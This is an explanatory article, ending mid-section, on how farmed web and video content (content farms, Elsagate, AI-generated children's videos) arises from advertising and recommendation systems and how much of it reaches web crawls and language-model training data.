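# Farmed web content in AI training data and its effect on learned norms

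## Web crawls, pretraining and learned norms

Farmed content is video or text produced in bulk to earn clicks, search rank or advertising money. Examples include how-to articles written to match popular search queries and the "Elsagate" videos, a wave of disturbing clips with familiar children's characters that drew public attention on YouTube in 2017. The companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect much of their training text from the public web, including farmed pages. From that text a model learns grammar and facts, but also a picture of how people behave and what they care about, which farmed content may distort.

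Suppose a content farm (a site or network of sites that publishes farmed text) posts ten thousand articles on the signs of a cheating partner, because worried people click on them. The articles are good evidence that the topic draws clicks, but poor evidence of how many partners cheat, and they contain almost nothing about whether readers were glad to have read them. A model trained on such pages might overstate infidelity or treat suspicion as normal in a relationship. It also might not, because it learns from novels, forums and research papers too, and its builders discard most of what they collect. What picture of people does a model learn if many of the pages and videos in its training set exist only because they drew clicks?

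### From web page to model

The path from web page to training data begins with a web crawl, in which a program downloads a page, notes its links and follows them to more pages. The largest public crawl comes from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit whose October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. The archive covers only part of the web, and the sample is skewed. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) explains that the crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, that the pages are heavily weighted towards English, and that a growing number of large sites block the crawler. Google lists buying and selling links for ranking purposes among its spam practices, and the links a content farm buys to climb the search results could plausibly also move it up the crawler's queue.

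Common Crawl deliberately leaves in material such as hate speech, because some researchers want to study it. Model builders therefore clean the archive before they use it. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used some filtered version of Common Crawl.

Cleaning starts with text extraction, in which a program keeps a web page's main text and discards the code, menus, notices and adverts around it. Common Crawl supplies a text version of its pages, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which documents a Turkish language model, reports that the team did not use it because it retains menus and boilerplate. The extraction step in *CuraWeb* (2026), a large English dataset, also strips out advertising. This is sensible for training, but it removes what is often the clearest sign to a human reader of why a page exists.

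A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which extracted documents to keep. The best-documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data, the code and the intermediate stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 Common Crawl archives with 252.6 billion documents. Their rules dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, pages with common spam phrases, and pages in languages other than English. These rules removed about 85% of the documents. The language rule probably accounts for a large part of that, so the 85% figure doesn't show how much spam was removed.

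Later, a classifier scored each remaining page by how closely it resembled a set of plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations rather than ordinary web text. Some developers now use language models for this. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), whose web data run to October 2025, fine-tuned two models as filters and kept only the pages classified as high-quality.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of documents. Exact copies are easy to remove because a program can compute a short fingerprint of each text and keep one document per fingerprint. The usual method for near-copies is MinHash. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of a fixed length, such as five words, and defines the similarity *s* of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so the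 program derives a set of fingerprints from each document's runs, sorts them into groups, and flags a pair only if all the fingerprints in at least one group match.

*MoganBert-TR* uses 14 groups of 8 fingerprints, so the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. At *s* = 0.9, a match is almost certain. If a farm copies an article and swaps every twentieth word for a synonym, each swap breaks five runs. Fifteen of every twenty runs survive, so *s* falls to 15/25, or 0.6, and the chance of a match drops to about 21%. Deduplication is therefore much weaker against light rewriting than against near-exact copying. Copying alone doesn't identify a farm either, since Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which a high number of copies was, if anything, a weak sign of good quality.

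| Stage in Olmo 3 | Web documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Used in pretraining | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

Other builders run the steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* first removes exact duplicates, which reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies a blocklist of spam and adult domains, which leaves 39.1 billion. The second cut is modest, but its size depends as much on which domains were listed as on what was on the web.

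The remaining text, usually combined with code, books or scientific papers, forms the corpus, the collection of documents a model is trained on. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log *p*, and training adjusts the model to lower the average error over the corpus. Every token counts equally in that average, regardless of who wrote the page, why they wrote it, or whether anyone liked reading it, so a token from a content farm counts as much as one from a diary.

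A page's weight in training changes with how often it appears. Olmo 3's builders chose a separate repetition schedule for each topic, including the best-scoring pages up to seven times and dropping low-scoring ones. The finished mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl. The filters therefore determine how much weight each remaining kind of page gets, as well as which pages are removed.

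Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In Olmo 3, it follows a short middle stage of training on selected data. The model first trains on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then on tasks with a reward. Human judgments can directly shape post-training. For example, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT partly by paying people to rank the model's answers. Post-training may change how a model answers questions about people without erasing what it learned in pretraining, so a finding about a pretrained model may not hold for the assistant built on it, and vice versa.

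Commercial developers follow the same outline but publish less detail. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a document on the models' training and safety tests, Anthropic lists public internet data, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, and includes deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods. Anthropic's (2026) training-data summary for Claude Opus 5 covers text and images and dates the company's own crawling to between March 2024 and July 2026. Baack found that some of the most popular models, including GPT-4, came with no information about their training data. Step-by-step counts come mostly from open projects such as Olmo 3 and can be applied to commercial models only by inference.

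### What makes content farmed

A page counts as farmed because of its purpose, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Google's spam policy similarly defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users, "no matter how it's created". An earlier rule covered automatically generated content, and Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) extended it to content produced by automation, people or any mixture of the two. Google's category is narrower than farmed content because it concerns only search rankings. It leaves out, for example, a video channel that depends on recommendations and advertising.

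People can write farmed content by hand. eHow, an instruction site that critics often call a content farm, pays freelance writers by the article. Scripts and templates can also produce it by filling one page with the names of five hundred towns in turn, stitching together passages from other sites, or copying an article and swapping in synonyms. Since capable language models arrived, a farm can also ask one for a thousand articles. Freelancers cost money, but they write new sentences, which deduplication leaves alone. Scripts are cheap but produce repetitive text, while a language model is cheap and can write new sentences every time.

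AI-generated text, meaning text that a language model wrote or substantially edited, overlaps with farmed content but is a different category. Some farmed content is written by people, such as a freelancer's article on a content farm, and some AI-generated text was not made for clicks, such as a scientist's abstract that a chatbot polished. Model builders also produce AI-generated text on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's middle training stage as synthetic, most of them mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Running an AI-writing detector over a crawl therefore does not measure how much of the crawl is farmed. Popular posts and state media are also separate from farmed content. A post that one person wrote and millions shared was not mass-produced, and state media publish in bulk to persuade people rather than to get clicks.

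Defining farmed content by purpose makes it hard to count, because the purpose isn't stated on the page and extraction may already have removed the adverts that hinted at it. Anyone who wants to count farmed pages has to use proxies, such as a list of known sites, stock spam phrases or a repeated template, and every count will miss the farmed pages that its proxy doesn't detect.

### What people do, approve of and want

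"Distorts" also needs careful definition, because a picture of people has several parts. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve or disapprove of. The paper notes that the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often what they typically do. A third notion is the endorsed preference, which is what people say on reflection that they want, as opposed to what they click on or watch.

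The three differ in the case of phones at the dinner table. In YouGov's *Phone Use* (2025), a survey of 1,129 American adults, 53% said they check their phone at least once during a meal with others, and 35% said they never do. Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Phones frequently come to family dinner for parents and kids alike*, reports a higher figure from a University of Arizona survey, more than 70% of parents and children, though that survey counts television. Yet in YouGov's *Screen Time* (2025), a separate survey of 1,148 adults, 71% called it unacceptable to look at a phone during dinner with family, and 19% called it acceptable.

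The endorsed preference matches neither. Asked about their phones in general, 40% told YouGov that they check more often than they would like, while 50% said they check about as often as they would like. Someone who knew only about the 71% would have guessed at a more regretful country. (Work meetings are the ordinary case, where behaviour and approval agree: 76% disapprove of looking at a phone there, and more people never do it than do.)

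Web text mixes evidence of what people do (the descriptive norm) with evidence of what they think people should do (the injunctive norm). Phone logs alone would show only the descriptive norm, and someone who learned the injunctive norm from etiquette columns alone would overestimate how closely people follow it. Farmed content adds a record of what draws clicks.

Clicks are weak evidence of the preferences people endorse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's mathematical model, when an item appeals to a user's impulsive side, the user moves on to the next item before their reflective side can decide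 whether to continue. Time on the platform can therefore rise while the benefit to the user falls. It can also rise because the content has improved, so time alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart. The model assumes a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare, which means that treating behaviour as preference is enough to cause the error.

People also infer norms from traces of other people's behavior, and someone can plant those traces. In a hospital parking garage, Cialdini and colleagues either littered the floor with handbills, wrappers and cups or cleaned it, then watched whether returning drivers dropped a handbill tucked under their windscreen wiper. On the littered floor 41% dropped it, compared with 11% on the clean floor. When drivers had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, the gap widened to 54% against 6%.

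A few experimenters had put the rubbish there on purpose, but it looked as though many visitors had chosen to drop it. In much the same way, a run of farmed pages in a corpus looks like the choices of many people but is the work of a few with a purpose. The comparison is limited because a driver has only one garage floor to go by, while a language model is trained on billions of pages, including many where people openly say what they disapprove of.

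Whether farmed content distorts a model's picture of people depends on how much of it gets into crawls and training sets, how much the filters catch, and whether the remainder shifts the model's account of what people do, approve of and want. Each question needs its own evidence, because filters could remove nearly all the farmed text in a crawl and the remainder could still outweigh everything else the corpus holds on some narrow topic. A shift could also affect one kind of norm but not others. For example, ten thousand articles about cheating partners might raise a model's estimate of how common infidelity is without changing its answer on whether people approve of it.

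## How advertising and recommendation produce farmed video and text

Farmed content exists because views earn money and software determines which videos and pages get them. The writer and artist James Bridle (2021) reports in *The Great Distractor* that YouTube's recommendation system chooses roughly 70% of what people watch on the platform, which has two billion monthly users. A producer who works out what that system promotes can make more of it, and if each video costs almost nothing to make, the producer can profit even if most of them fail.

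### The production loop

When a viewer finishes a video, YouTube's software predicts how they will respond to each of an enormous number of candidates for the next one, and shows the few with the best predictions. In 2016 YouTube's engineers described a system that ranked videos by expected watch time, which is roughly the chance that a viewer clicks multiplied by the minutes they then watch. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking one video and would watch it for three minutes, and a 2% chance of clicking another and would watch it for ten. The first scores 0.3 minutes and the second 0.2, so the first ranks higher, even if the few people who watched the second liked it far more. Search engines use other signals, such as how well a page matches the query and which sites link to it, but a high position brings visits there too.

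YouTube runs adverts on a channel's videos and shares the revenue with the channel's owner. If the owner earns $1 per thousand views, a cartoon that cost $5,000 to make needs five million views to break even, and a clip that cost $5 needs five thousand. A producer of $5 clips can also profit when most of them fail. If ninety-nine out of a hundred get no views and the last one gets a million, the hundred cost $500 and bring in $1,000. Real rates vary with the country, season and advertiser, but at any given rate the $5 clip needs a thousandth of the cartoon's audience to break even.

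Producers can't easily predict which clip will be a hit, but view counts are public, so they and their rivals can copy it afterwards. In a discussion that Brookings (2026) published, a speaker described YouTube tutorials on earning money from "faceless" children's videos, in which the maker never appears. The advice was to use AI and "just make them at scale and something will trend".

Producers change the characters, the colours or the words in the title so that each copy matches different searches, because identical videos would mostly compete with one another. According to *Better filters won't cure this* (2017), an article in The Register, children's animation suits this approach because standards are lower than in other animation and a studio can reuse the same character models and motion-capture files almost endlessly. The new videos then enter the ranking, and producers use their viewing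 figures to decide what to copy next.

### Elsagate

Elsagate-type videos had been on YouTube since about 2014. An early hit was Webs and Tiaras, a channel launched in 2016, on which adults dressed as Spider-Man, Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* and the Joker acted out odd scenes to music. The scenes had no dialogue, so they needed no translation. Several nearly identical channels soon appeared, and cheap animations with the same characters spread alongside them.

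Many of these videos were silly and harmless, but The Verge's *Inside Elsagate* (2017) reports that others showed the characters buried alive, kidnapped or stuck with needles. The Week's *Does 'Elsagate' prove YouTube is too big to control?* describes a clip, found by searching for "Peppa Pig dentist", in which someone tortures Peppa, she turns into a series of Iron Man robots, and the robots perform a "Learn Colours" dance. The story is nonsense, but it makes more sense as a response to the ranking, because a pig, a superhero and a lesson on colours each match something that parents and small children look for.

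The titles followed the same logic. The A.V. Club's *Take a trip to the automated hellscape of YouTube videos* lists terms that recurred, including "bad baby", "finger family", "tantrum", "colors" and "education". Cluley's *YouTube isn't for kids* relays a WIRED report on a cartoon in which a woman with Minnie Mouse's head falls down an escalator and bleeds in the machinery while her children cry. Its title began "Minnie Mouse Mommy Has Pregnancy Problem & Doctor Treats Episodes!" and also named Mickey Mouse and Donald Duck. The video got more than three million views in a day, and YouTube's family-friendly restricted mode did not block it.

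Public attention peaked in November 2017, when the New York Times reported on disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app and Bridle published a long essay on Medium two days later. In *The trouble with Peppa Pig*, the media scholar David Buckingham (2018) says the essay covers toy unboxings, surprise eggs, endless versions of nursery rhymes and re-edited cartoons, on channels with hundreds of videos and millions of subscribers. Bridle accused people of using YouTube to frighten and traumatise children systematically. The essay's more lasting argument was that parodies, knock-offs and automated output had copied one another for so long that viewers could no longer tell them apart, and that human producers had to "end up impersonating the machine" by working to the same formula as a program.

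Bridle worked from examples and view counts, which are good evidence that the formats drew huge audiences. They are weaker evidence of how much violence children watched, because nobody counted what share of children's viewing consisted of the injections and burials. In a talk the following April, *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube*, Bridle said that a search for "surprise eggs" returned 10 million videos, one of them with 30 million views, but a man opening chocolate eggs is strange rather than frightening.

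### How a few characters become thousands of titles

A few short lists can produce many titles. For example, a producer could start with six characters (Elsa, Spider-Man, the Joker, Peppa Pig, Minnie Mouse and Iron Man), eight plots (such as a trip to the dentist, an injection, a kidnapping and a tantrum), six search phrases ("learn colors", "finger family", "nursery rhymes", "bad baby", "superheroes" and "education") and five costume colours. Each title would combine characters, a plot, two search phrases and a colour. A typical result would be "Elsa & Joker Go to the Dentist in Red! Learn Colors Finger Family".

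| Ingredient | Choices | Titles so far |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six characters | 15 | 15 |
| One of eight plots | 8 | 120 |
| Two of six search phrases | 15 | 1,800 |
| One of five costume colours | 5 | 9,000 |

The studio has built six character models and eight animations for 9,000 titles. It needs only 600 different videos, since swapping the search phrases doesn't change the picture. A seventh character would raise the number of pairs from 15 to 21, adding 3,600 titles for a total of 12,600.

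Each title is another chance to match a search or to appear next to an official cartoon. In 2017 the YouTube Kids app picked its autoplay suggestions by shared keywords or similar audiences, as The Week explains, and no human screened them first. The studio doesn't have to upload all 9,000 combinations. It can try a few hundred, see which ones draw views, and then upload close variations of those.

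### YouTube's removals

YouTube responded mainly by cutting off payment. In June 2017 it said it would remove adverts from videos that showed family characters in violent or otherwise inappropriate situations. On 22 November, Johanna Wright reported in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had since removed adverts from 3 million videos, and then from another 500,000. In the previous week it had also closed more than 50 channels and deleted thousands of videos. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Details Its Efforts To Remove More Than 150,000 Inappropriate Children's Videos* (2017), these had together drawn billions of views.

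A few days later the company gave BuzzFeed News larger figures, reported in *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos*. It had closed more than 270 accounts, deleted over 150,000 videos, and removed adverts from nearly 2 million videos and 50,000 channels "masquerading as family-friendly". The deleted videos were of real children, not Elsagate cartoons. BuzzFeed News linked the deletions to footage of children in distress or revealing clothing, while *Lewd comments cause YouTube to pull videos of children* (2017) reports that YouTube acted because viewers had left sexual comments, often under innocent videos.

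The advertising figures measure farmed video more closely, but they are also rough. The June rule applied even to satire, so the 3.5 million videos will include comedy for adults that was not mass-produced. In January 2018 YouTube also raised the audience a channel needs before it can earn from adverts. Most of the channels that no longer qualified had been making less than $100 a year, according to The Drum's *YouTube doubles down on brand safety, promising greater transparency for advertisers* (2018). The change probably had little effect on large farms, which could meet the new requirement with one successful video a month.

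Videos in this format continued to appear after the removals. In 2021 WIRED found grotesque animations for fans of the games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*, though it did not consider them a direct repeat of the earlier videos, partly because they were not on the YouTube Kids app.

### Who made the videos, and why

Reporters traced a few producers. The New York Times linked Super Zeus TV, a channel of counterfeit cartoons, to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man confirmed that his partners made the videos with a team of about 100 people. One of the creators of Webs and Tiaras told Tubefilter that the channel was a project among friends in Canada and had never used bots to raise its views. Members of r/ElsaGate, a Reddit forum that collected examples, concluded that many of the cartoons were probably made with Crazytalk Animator, a commercial animation program. Boing Boing's *#Elsagate*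 (2017) called this credible and noted another forum post that connected the videos to free mobile games that recombined characters in the same way.

Most of this material is made for money, but not every strange cartoon comes from a farm. Common Sense Media's *What's the deal with disturbing YouTube videos* points to "YouTube Poop", a genre in which hobbyists re-edit children's shows to amuse one another and mock the platform. A parody and a farmed cartoon can look identical to a parent or to a classifier trained to find disturbing videos.

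Some forum members went much further and believed the videos were part of an organised plot to groom children for sexual abuse, an idea Boing Boing compared to Pizzagate, the false 2016 conspiracy theory about a Washington pizzeria. One member told The Verge that the purpose might be mind control, and added, "No evidence to back this up". Another theory was that a recurring sequence of red, blue, yellow, pink and green was a code that triggered conditioned responses. The sequence can be explained without a code, because naming colours is an ordinary children's game and "colors" was one of the most common keywords. The forum's moderators banned side theories about paedophile rings, and most members dismissed the colour code as far-fetched.

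No evidence has emerged for the grooming plot. It gained some plausibility from two real but separate problems. Predators left comments under videos of children, and some channels filmed children who were frightened or crying. YouTube closed the largest of those channels, Toy Freaks, in November 2017. Authorities investigated the father who ran it and brought no charges. Neither problem shows that the people who animated Elsa at the dentist wanted anything except views.

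### AI-made children's videos

Generative AI removed most of the remaining cost of production, since a producer no longer needs costumes, actors or character models. In 2025 WIRED reported on a new wave of AI-made horror that seemed to target young viewers. Android Authority describes the videos as a mixture of Minions, Thomas the Tank Engine, body horror and many cats.

The New York Times looked at what YouTube recommends to small children in February 2026. Arijeta Lajka explains in *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* that, over several weeks, reporters opened a private browser, played a video from a popular channel such as CoComelon or Ms. Rachel, and scrolled through the recommended Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos by eye and with an AI detector. In one session that began with CoComelon's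 "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The AI clips ran no longer than about 30 seconds. In one version of "Old MacDonald", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

The 40% comes from a single session in a private browser with no viewing history, so a particular child might see far more or far less. AI video is also likely to be most concentrated in Shorts, because most of the tools produce short clips by default. In November 2025, Kapwing, a video-editing software company, put low-quality AI video at about 21% of YouTube's feed, according to LA School Report. The two figures measure different things, but by either one, AI clips are a routine part of what YouTube recommends.

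After the Times sent YouTube five example channels, the company barred all five from earning advertising revenue and from appearing on YouTube Kids. It also deleted a video in which animals change colour after someone injects them. The scene is very close to a 2017 plot in which Spider-Man injects Elsa with bright liquid. Similar videos stayed up on the same channel. YouTube requires creators to label realistic AI footage, but not animated AI videos for children. In April the children's advocacy group Fairplay sent YouTube an open letter of protest. Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) reports that 135 organisations signed it, including the American Federation of Teachers.

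A channel called Jo Jo Funland posted more than 10,000 videos in its first seven months, or roughly 50 a day, while Sesame Street has put about 3,900 on YouTube in 20 years. At Jo Jo Funland's rate, a producer could publish all 9,000 titles from the example above in six months.

Most of the AI channels in the Times investigation gave no indication of who owned them, but one creator, Syeda Jaria Hassan, agreed to talk. Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, taught herself to use Google's Whisk and the video generator Runway, and now makes AI videos for children full-time. Asked whether the effects distract children, she replied that television has relied on similar effects for years. The article doesn't give her income, but the work evidently competes with other jobs open to her. A creator like her can sincerely want to teach the alphabet and still depend on the same ranking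 and adverts as a studio that wants only money.

### Farmed text

Farmed text first reached readers through search engines. In the late 2000s Demand Media, the company behind eHow, used software to choose article titles based on popular search queries and the prices advertisers paid for the words in them. It then paid freelancers around $15 to write each article. By 2011 complaints about such pages in search results were common. That February Google introduced a ranking change, later called Panda, that lowered the ranking of sites that copied others or offered little of use. Google said the change noticeably affected about 12% of American searches. Articles were still as cheap to produce, but they drew fewer visits, and several large content farms lost much of their traffic.

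Farms that skip the freelancers leave cruder traces. Working at Google, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, ran a detector for machine-written text over 500 million English pages from Common Crawl and inspected pages with the most extreme scores. They found:

- keyword pages, which string search terms together without forming sentences;
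- pages that had apparently gone from English into another language and back;
- essay farms, which sell students essays that a program may have written;
- adult pages with long passages of hidden nonsense, probably there for search engines to read.

One of the low-quality samples is a stitched page, where phrases such as "how to lose weight by swimming laps" appear mid-sentence in a story about a commander and two jars of bamboo sake. Someone seems to have used a piece of fiction as filler and inserted the search terms. Other pages were translated into another language and back. This gives a farm that copies an article new wording for the same content, which would probably get the copy past deduplication.

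Essay farms earn from sales rather than adverts, but they need search traffic just as much. The detector found all these pages because they read badly. It would have scored a tidy $15 article as ordinary prose, so the list is evidence only about the cruder farmed pages.

Language models have since made tidy prose very easy to produce. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) tested the sites in Bing's top 20 results for 2,000 article titles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. Of the 10,232 sites with enough text to judge, 1,019 (about 10%) consisted mostly of AI-generated text. Many looked like generic blogs with a lot of adverts and made-up authors. Their rankings were not statistically significantly lower than those of the other sites, so Bing did not appear to be demoting them. The share may well be lower for other searches, because content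 farms have always targeted how-to questions. False positives are a smaller concern, since the detector wrongly flagged only 1.2% of sites from before ChatGPT.

Company blogs follow a similar loop. A firm that sells accounting software publishes articles on tax deadlines to attract customers through search, so a high rank is valuable even without adverts. For *SlopShape* (2026), a study from the company Sitefire, Jochen Madler took 2,250 posts that people wrote for 268 company websites before ChatGPT, and had five AI models write their own posts from briefs based on the originals. A classifier that looked only at structure, such as the order of points and the kind of evidence, could tell the AI posts from the human ones almost perfectly. All five models kept using the same few structures, while the human posts were more varied. The AI posts were written for the experiment, so they show what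 a company gets from one prompt and no editing, but not how many companies publish posts made that way.

Little is known so far about who runs the AI-written sites. He et al. note that some seem to exist for the adverts, and leave the owners and their motives to future research. The sites' income is also harder to trace than that of YouTube channels, because a website's visits aren't public and its adverts usually come through intermediaries.

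How farms earn money may also be changing. Madler cites research showing that editing a page can raise its visibility in AI search answers by up to 40%, while stuffing it with keywords does almost nothing. Other research he cites found that Google's AI summaries cut traffic to some Wikipedia articles by about 15%. If people read the summary and skip the page, a farm that depends on adverts loses money, but a company that gets its product into the summary may not mind the lost visits.

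### Attention without approval

Producers are paid for attention and cover their own costs, so the loop favours whatever holds attention most cheaply. Such content is sometimes useful. A hurried article on unblocking a sink may be all the reader needs, and a good, cheap video can also succeed. But whether people approve of the content or benefit from it affects its success only if it changes what they click or how long they stay.

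Watch time and clicks can overstate how much a viewer valued a video. 404 Media's *AI Generated Boring History Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes AI-made videos, most of them over three hours long, with titles like "Unusual Medieval Cures for Common Illnesses". The writer had tried them as something to fall asleep to. A viewer who falls asleep after ten minutes may add hours of watch time. Common Sense Media points out that clicking on a cartoon out of horror also signals to YouTube that the viewer would like another.

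YouTube collects likes, dislikes and survey answers, which could correct some of this. But toddlers don't answer surveys, and many Elsagate channels turned off the like and dislike buttons and filled their comments with praise from similar channels. A mother in Texas told Lajka that she deleted the app after finding disturbing Shorts in her two-year-old's history. Her daughter's views had already counted, and YouTube couldn't tell from the deletion which videos had prompted it.

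## How much farmed content web crawls and training sets contain

A farmed page can enter a training set only if a crawler fetches it, and crawlers don't fetch most of the web. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's archive holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, or about 65 pages per domain. About 0.7 billion of the pages had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. How much farmed text ends up in such an archive depends on how the crawler divides its visits among sites and which sites allow it.

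### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl favours well-linked domains. It builds a web graph, which maps the links between domains, and uses it to give every domain a score called harmonic centrality. The score of a domain *x* is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over all other domains *y*, where *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A domain one link away adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to *x* adds nothing. The crawler visits high-scoring domains more often, so more of their pages reach the archive (Burns, 2026, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*). Common Crawl also publishes PageRank, which estimates how often someone clicking links at random would land on a domain.

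After choosing domains, Common Crawl has to find pages within them. For its July 2017 archive, it started from the 50 million top-ranked hosts and added 300 million new pages within four links of their home pages. It added another 250 million at random from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. A content farm can list all its articles in a sitemap, so crawlers can find them without links from other pages.

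A content farm can be crawled even if few other sites link to it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted domains by PageRank and estimated how many pages each tier supplied to the August 2026 archive, counting only pages with a reasonable amount of text. The top 0.001% of domains, which include WordPress.org, Vimeo and the Internet Archive, supplied 2.7% of the pages. The bottom 99% supplied 70.5%. The crawler visits a well-linked domain far more than a typical one, but most of the archive comes from small sites with few inbound links.

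### Link farms and blocked crawlers

A link farm is a group of sites that exist to link to a customer's site and raise its score. The crudest link farms do little to raise a site's harmonic centrality. If the owner of a content farm registers 1,000 new domains and links them all directly to the farm, each adds one point, for a total of 1,000. If the owner instead buys one link from a popular site that 10 million domains can reach in two links, those domains can now reach the farm in three. Each then adds at most a third of a point, for a total of up to 3.3 million.

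Burns, who works for Common Crawl, similarly advises search marketers that one link from a site deep in the web's core could help more than dozens from isolated sites. Marketers want the score because they hope a larger presence in training data will lead chatbots to mention their brands. One consultant built a free tool that looks up the scores of about 18 million domains, and Common Crawl publishes its own guide for site owners who want the crawler to find them. Content farms can use the same tools, though nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

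Link spam has certainly swollen Common Crawl's web graph. In summer 2025, the graph contained 207.6 million domains, 161.4 million of which had no outgoing links. For April to June 2026, Foppiano reported 121.1 million domains, 77.5 million of them without outgoing links. Domains without outgoing links therefore fell by 84 million, while those with outgoing links fell by less than 3 million. Visokay and colleagues attribute swings in the number of domains to changes that Common Crawl made to combat link spam. They also report that the crawler doesn't fetch link-farm domains without outgoing links, so the clean-up probably changed the graph much more than the archive.

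Publishers also change the mix of content in web crawls by blocking crawlers, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files from reputable news sites and misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked CCBot, compared with under 5% of the misinformation sites. The gap is recent, since only 23% of the reputable sites blocked any AI crawler in September 2023.

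When news publishers block crawlers, the farmed share of a crawl can rise even if no new farmed pages appear. Suppose an archive holds 10 farmed pages for every 100 pages of reputable news, so farmed pages are about 9% of the combined total. If publishers withdraw 45 of every 100 news pages, the farmed share rises to about 15%.

How much this happens in practice is uncertain. Many misinformation sites seek clicks, as content farms do, but the two groups are not the same, and news is a small part of the web. Older archives still contain pages from publishers who now block the crawler. Common Crawl warns that hosting networks and firewalls now often block AI crawlers by default, which could exclude both content farms and hobbyist sites from its crawls.

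### Choosing pages by sampled quality

Common Crawl built its archive as a broad sample of the web, not as a training set. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), of Common Crawl, asked how a crawler should divide its visits to collect good training text. Ostendorff scored 3 million pages on 532,628 hosts from an archive made in early 2024, using ten of the classifiers that model builders use to filter data. (A host is a full site name such as blog.example.com, so one domain can have several.) "Quality" in this work means a classifier's prediction that a page will be useful for training.

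Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores, depending on the classifier. A few pages from a host therefore give a fair idea of the rest. The score of three sampled pages correlated at 0.53 with the quality of the host's remaining pages.

Ostendorff then simulated crawlers that could fetch only 10% of the pages in the collection. A crawler that visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality, a link-based measure, collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as one that chose hosts at random. A crawler that knew each host's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Links are therefore a poor guide to which pages the classifiers score highly, and for one classifier they did worse than random choice.

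A better method was to fetch three pages from every host, score them, and use the rest of the budget on the hosts with the best samples. At small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because the choice of hosts matters less when a crawler can fetch nearly everything.

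How fully Common Crawl covered a host had almost no relation to the quality of its pages. Across 5.7 million hosts, the correlation between coverage and the share of pages that passed a strict filter was −0.08. Ostendorff estimates that the crawler had the addresses of another 58 million good pages but did not fetch them, assuming that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. News publishers and scholarly archives were prominent among the hosts it covered poorly.

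These gains come from simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. Nobody has yet run a live crawl this way or trained a model on the result. Crawling this way could either reduce or increase the amount of farmed content in the archive. The crawler would probably leave a site after finding three pages of strung-together keywords, but it would fetch every page of a farm whose first three articles were tidy explanations, which might be much more of that farm's text than the archive would otherwise contain.

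### Counts of AI-generated text

The large recent studies of web crawls measure AI-generated text rather than farmed content, because detectors exist for AI-generated text. Pew Research Center drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives, the latest from July 2026, for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Its researchers used Open Pangram, a freely available detector, to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. These made up 10% of the July sample and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

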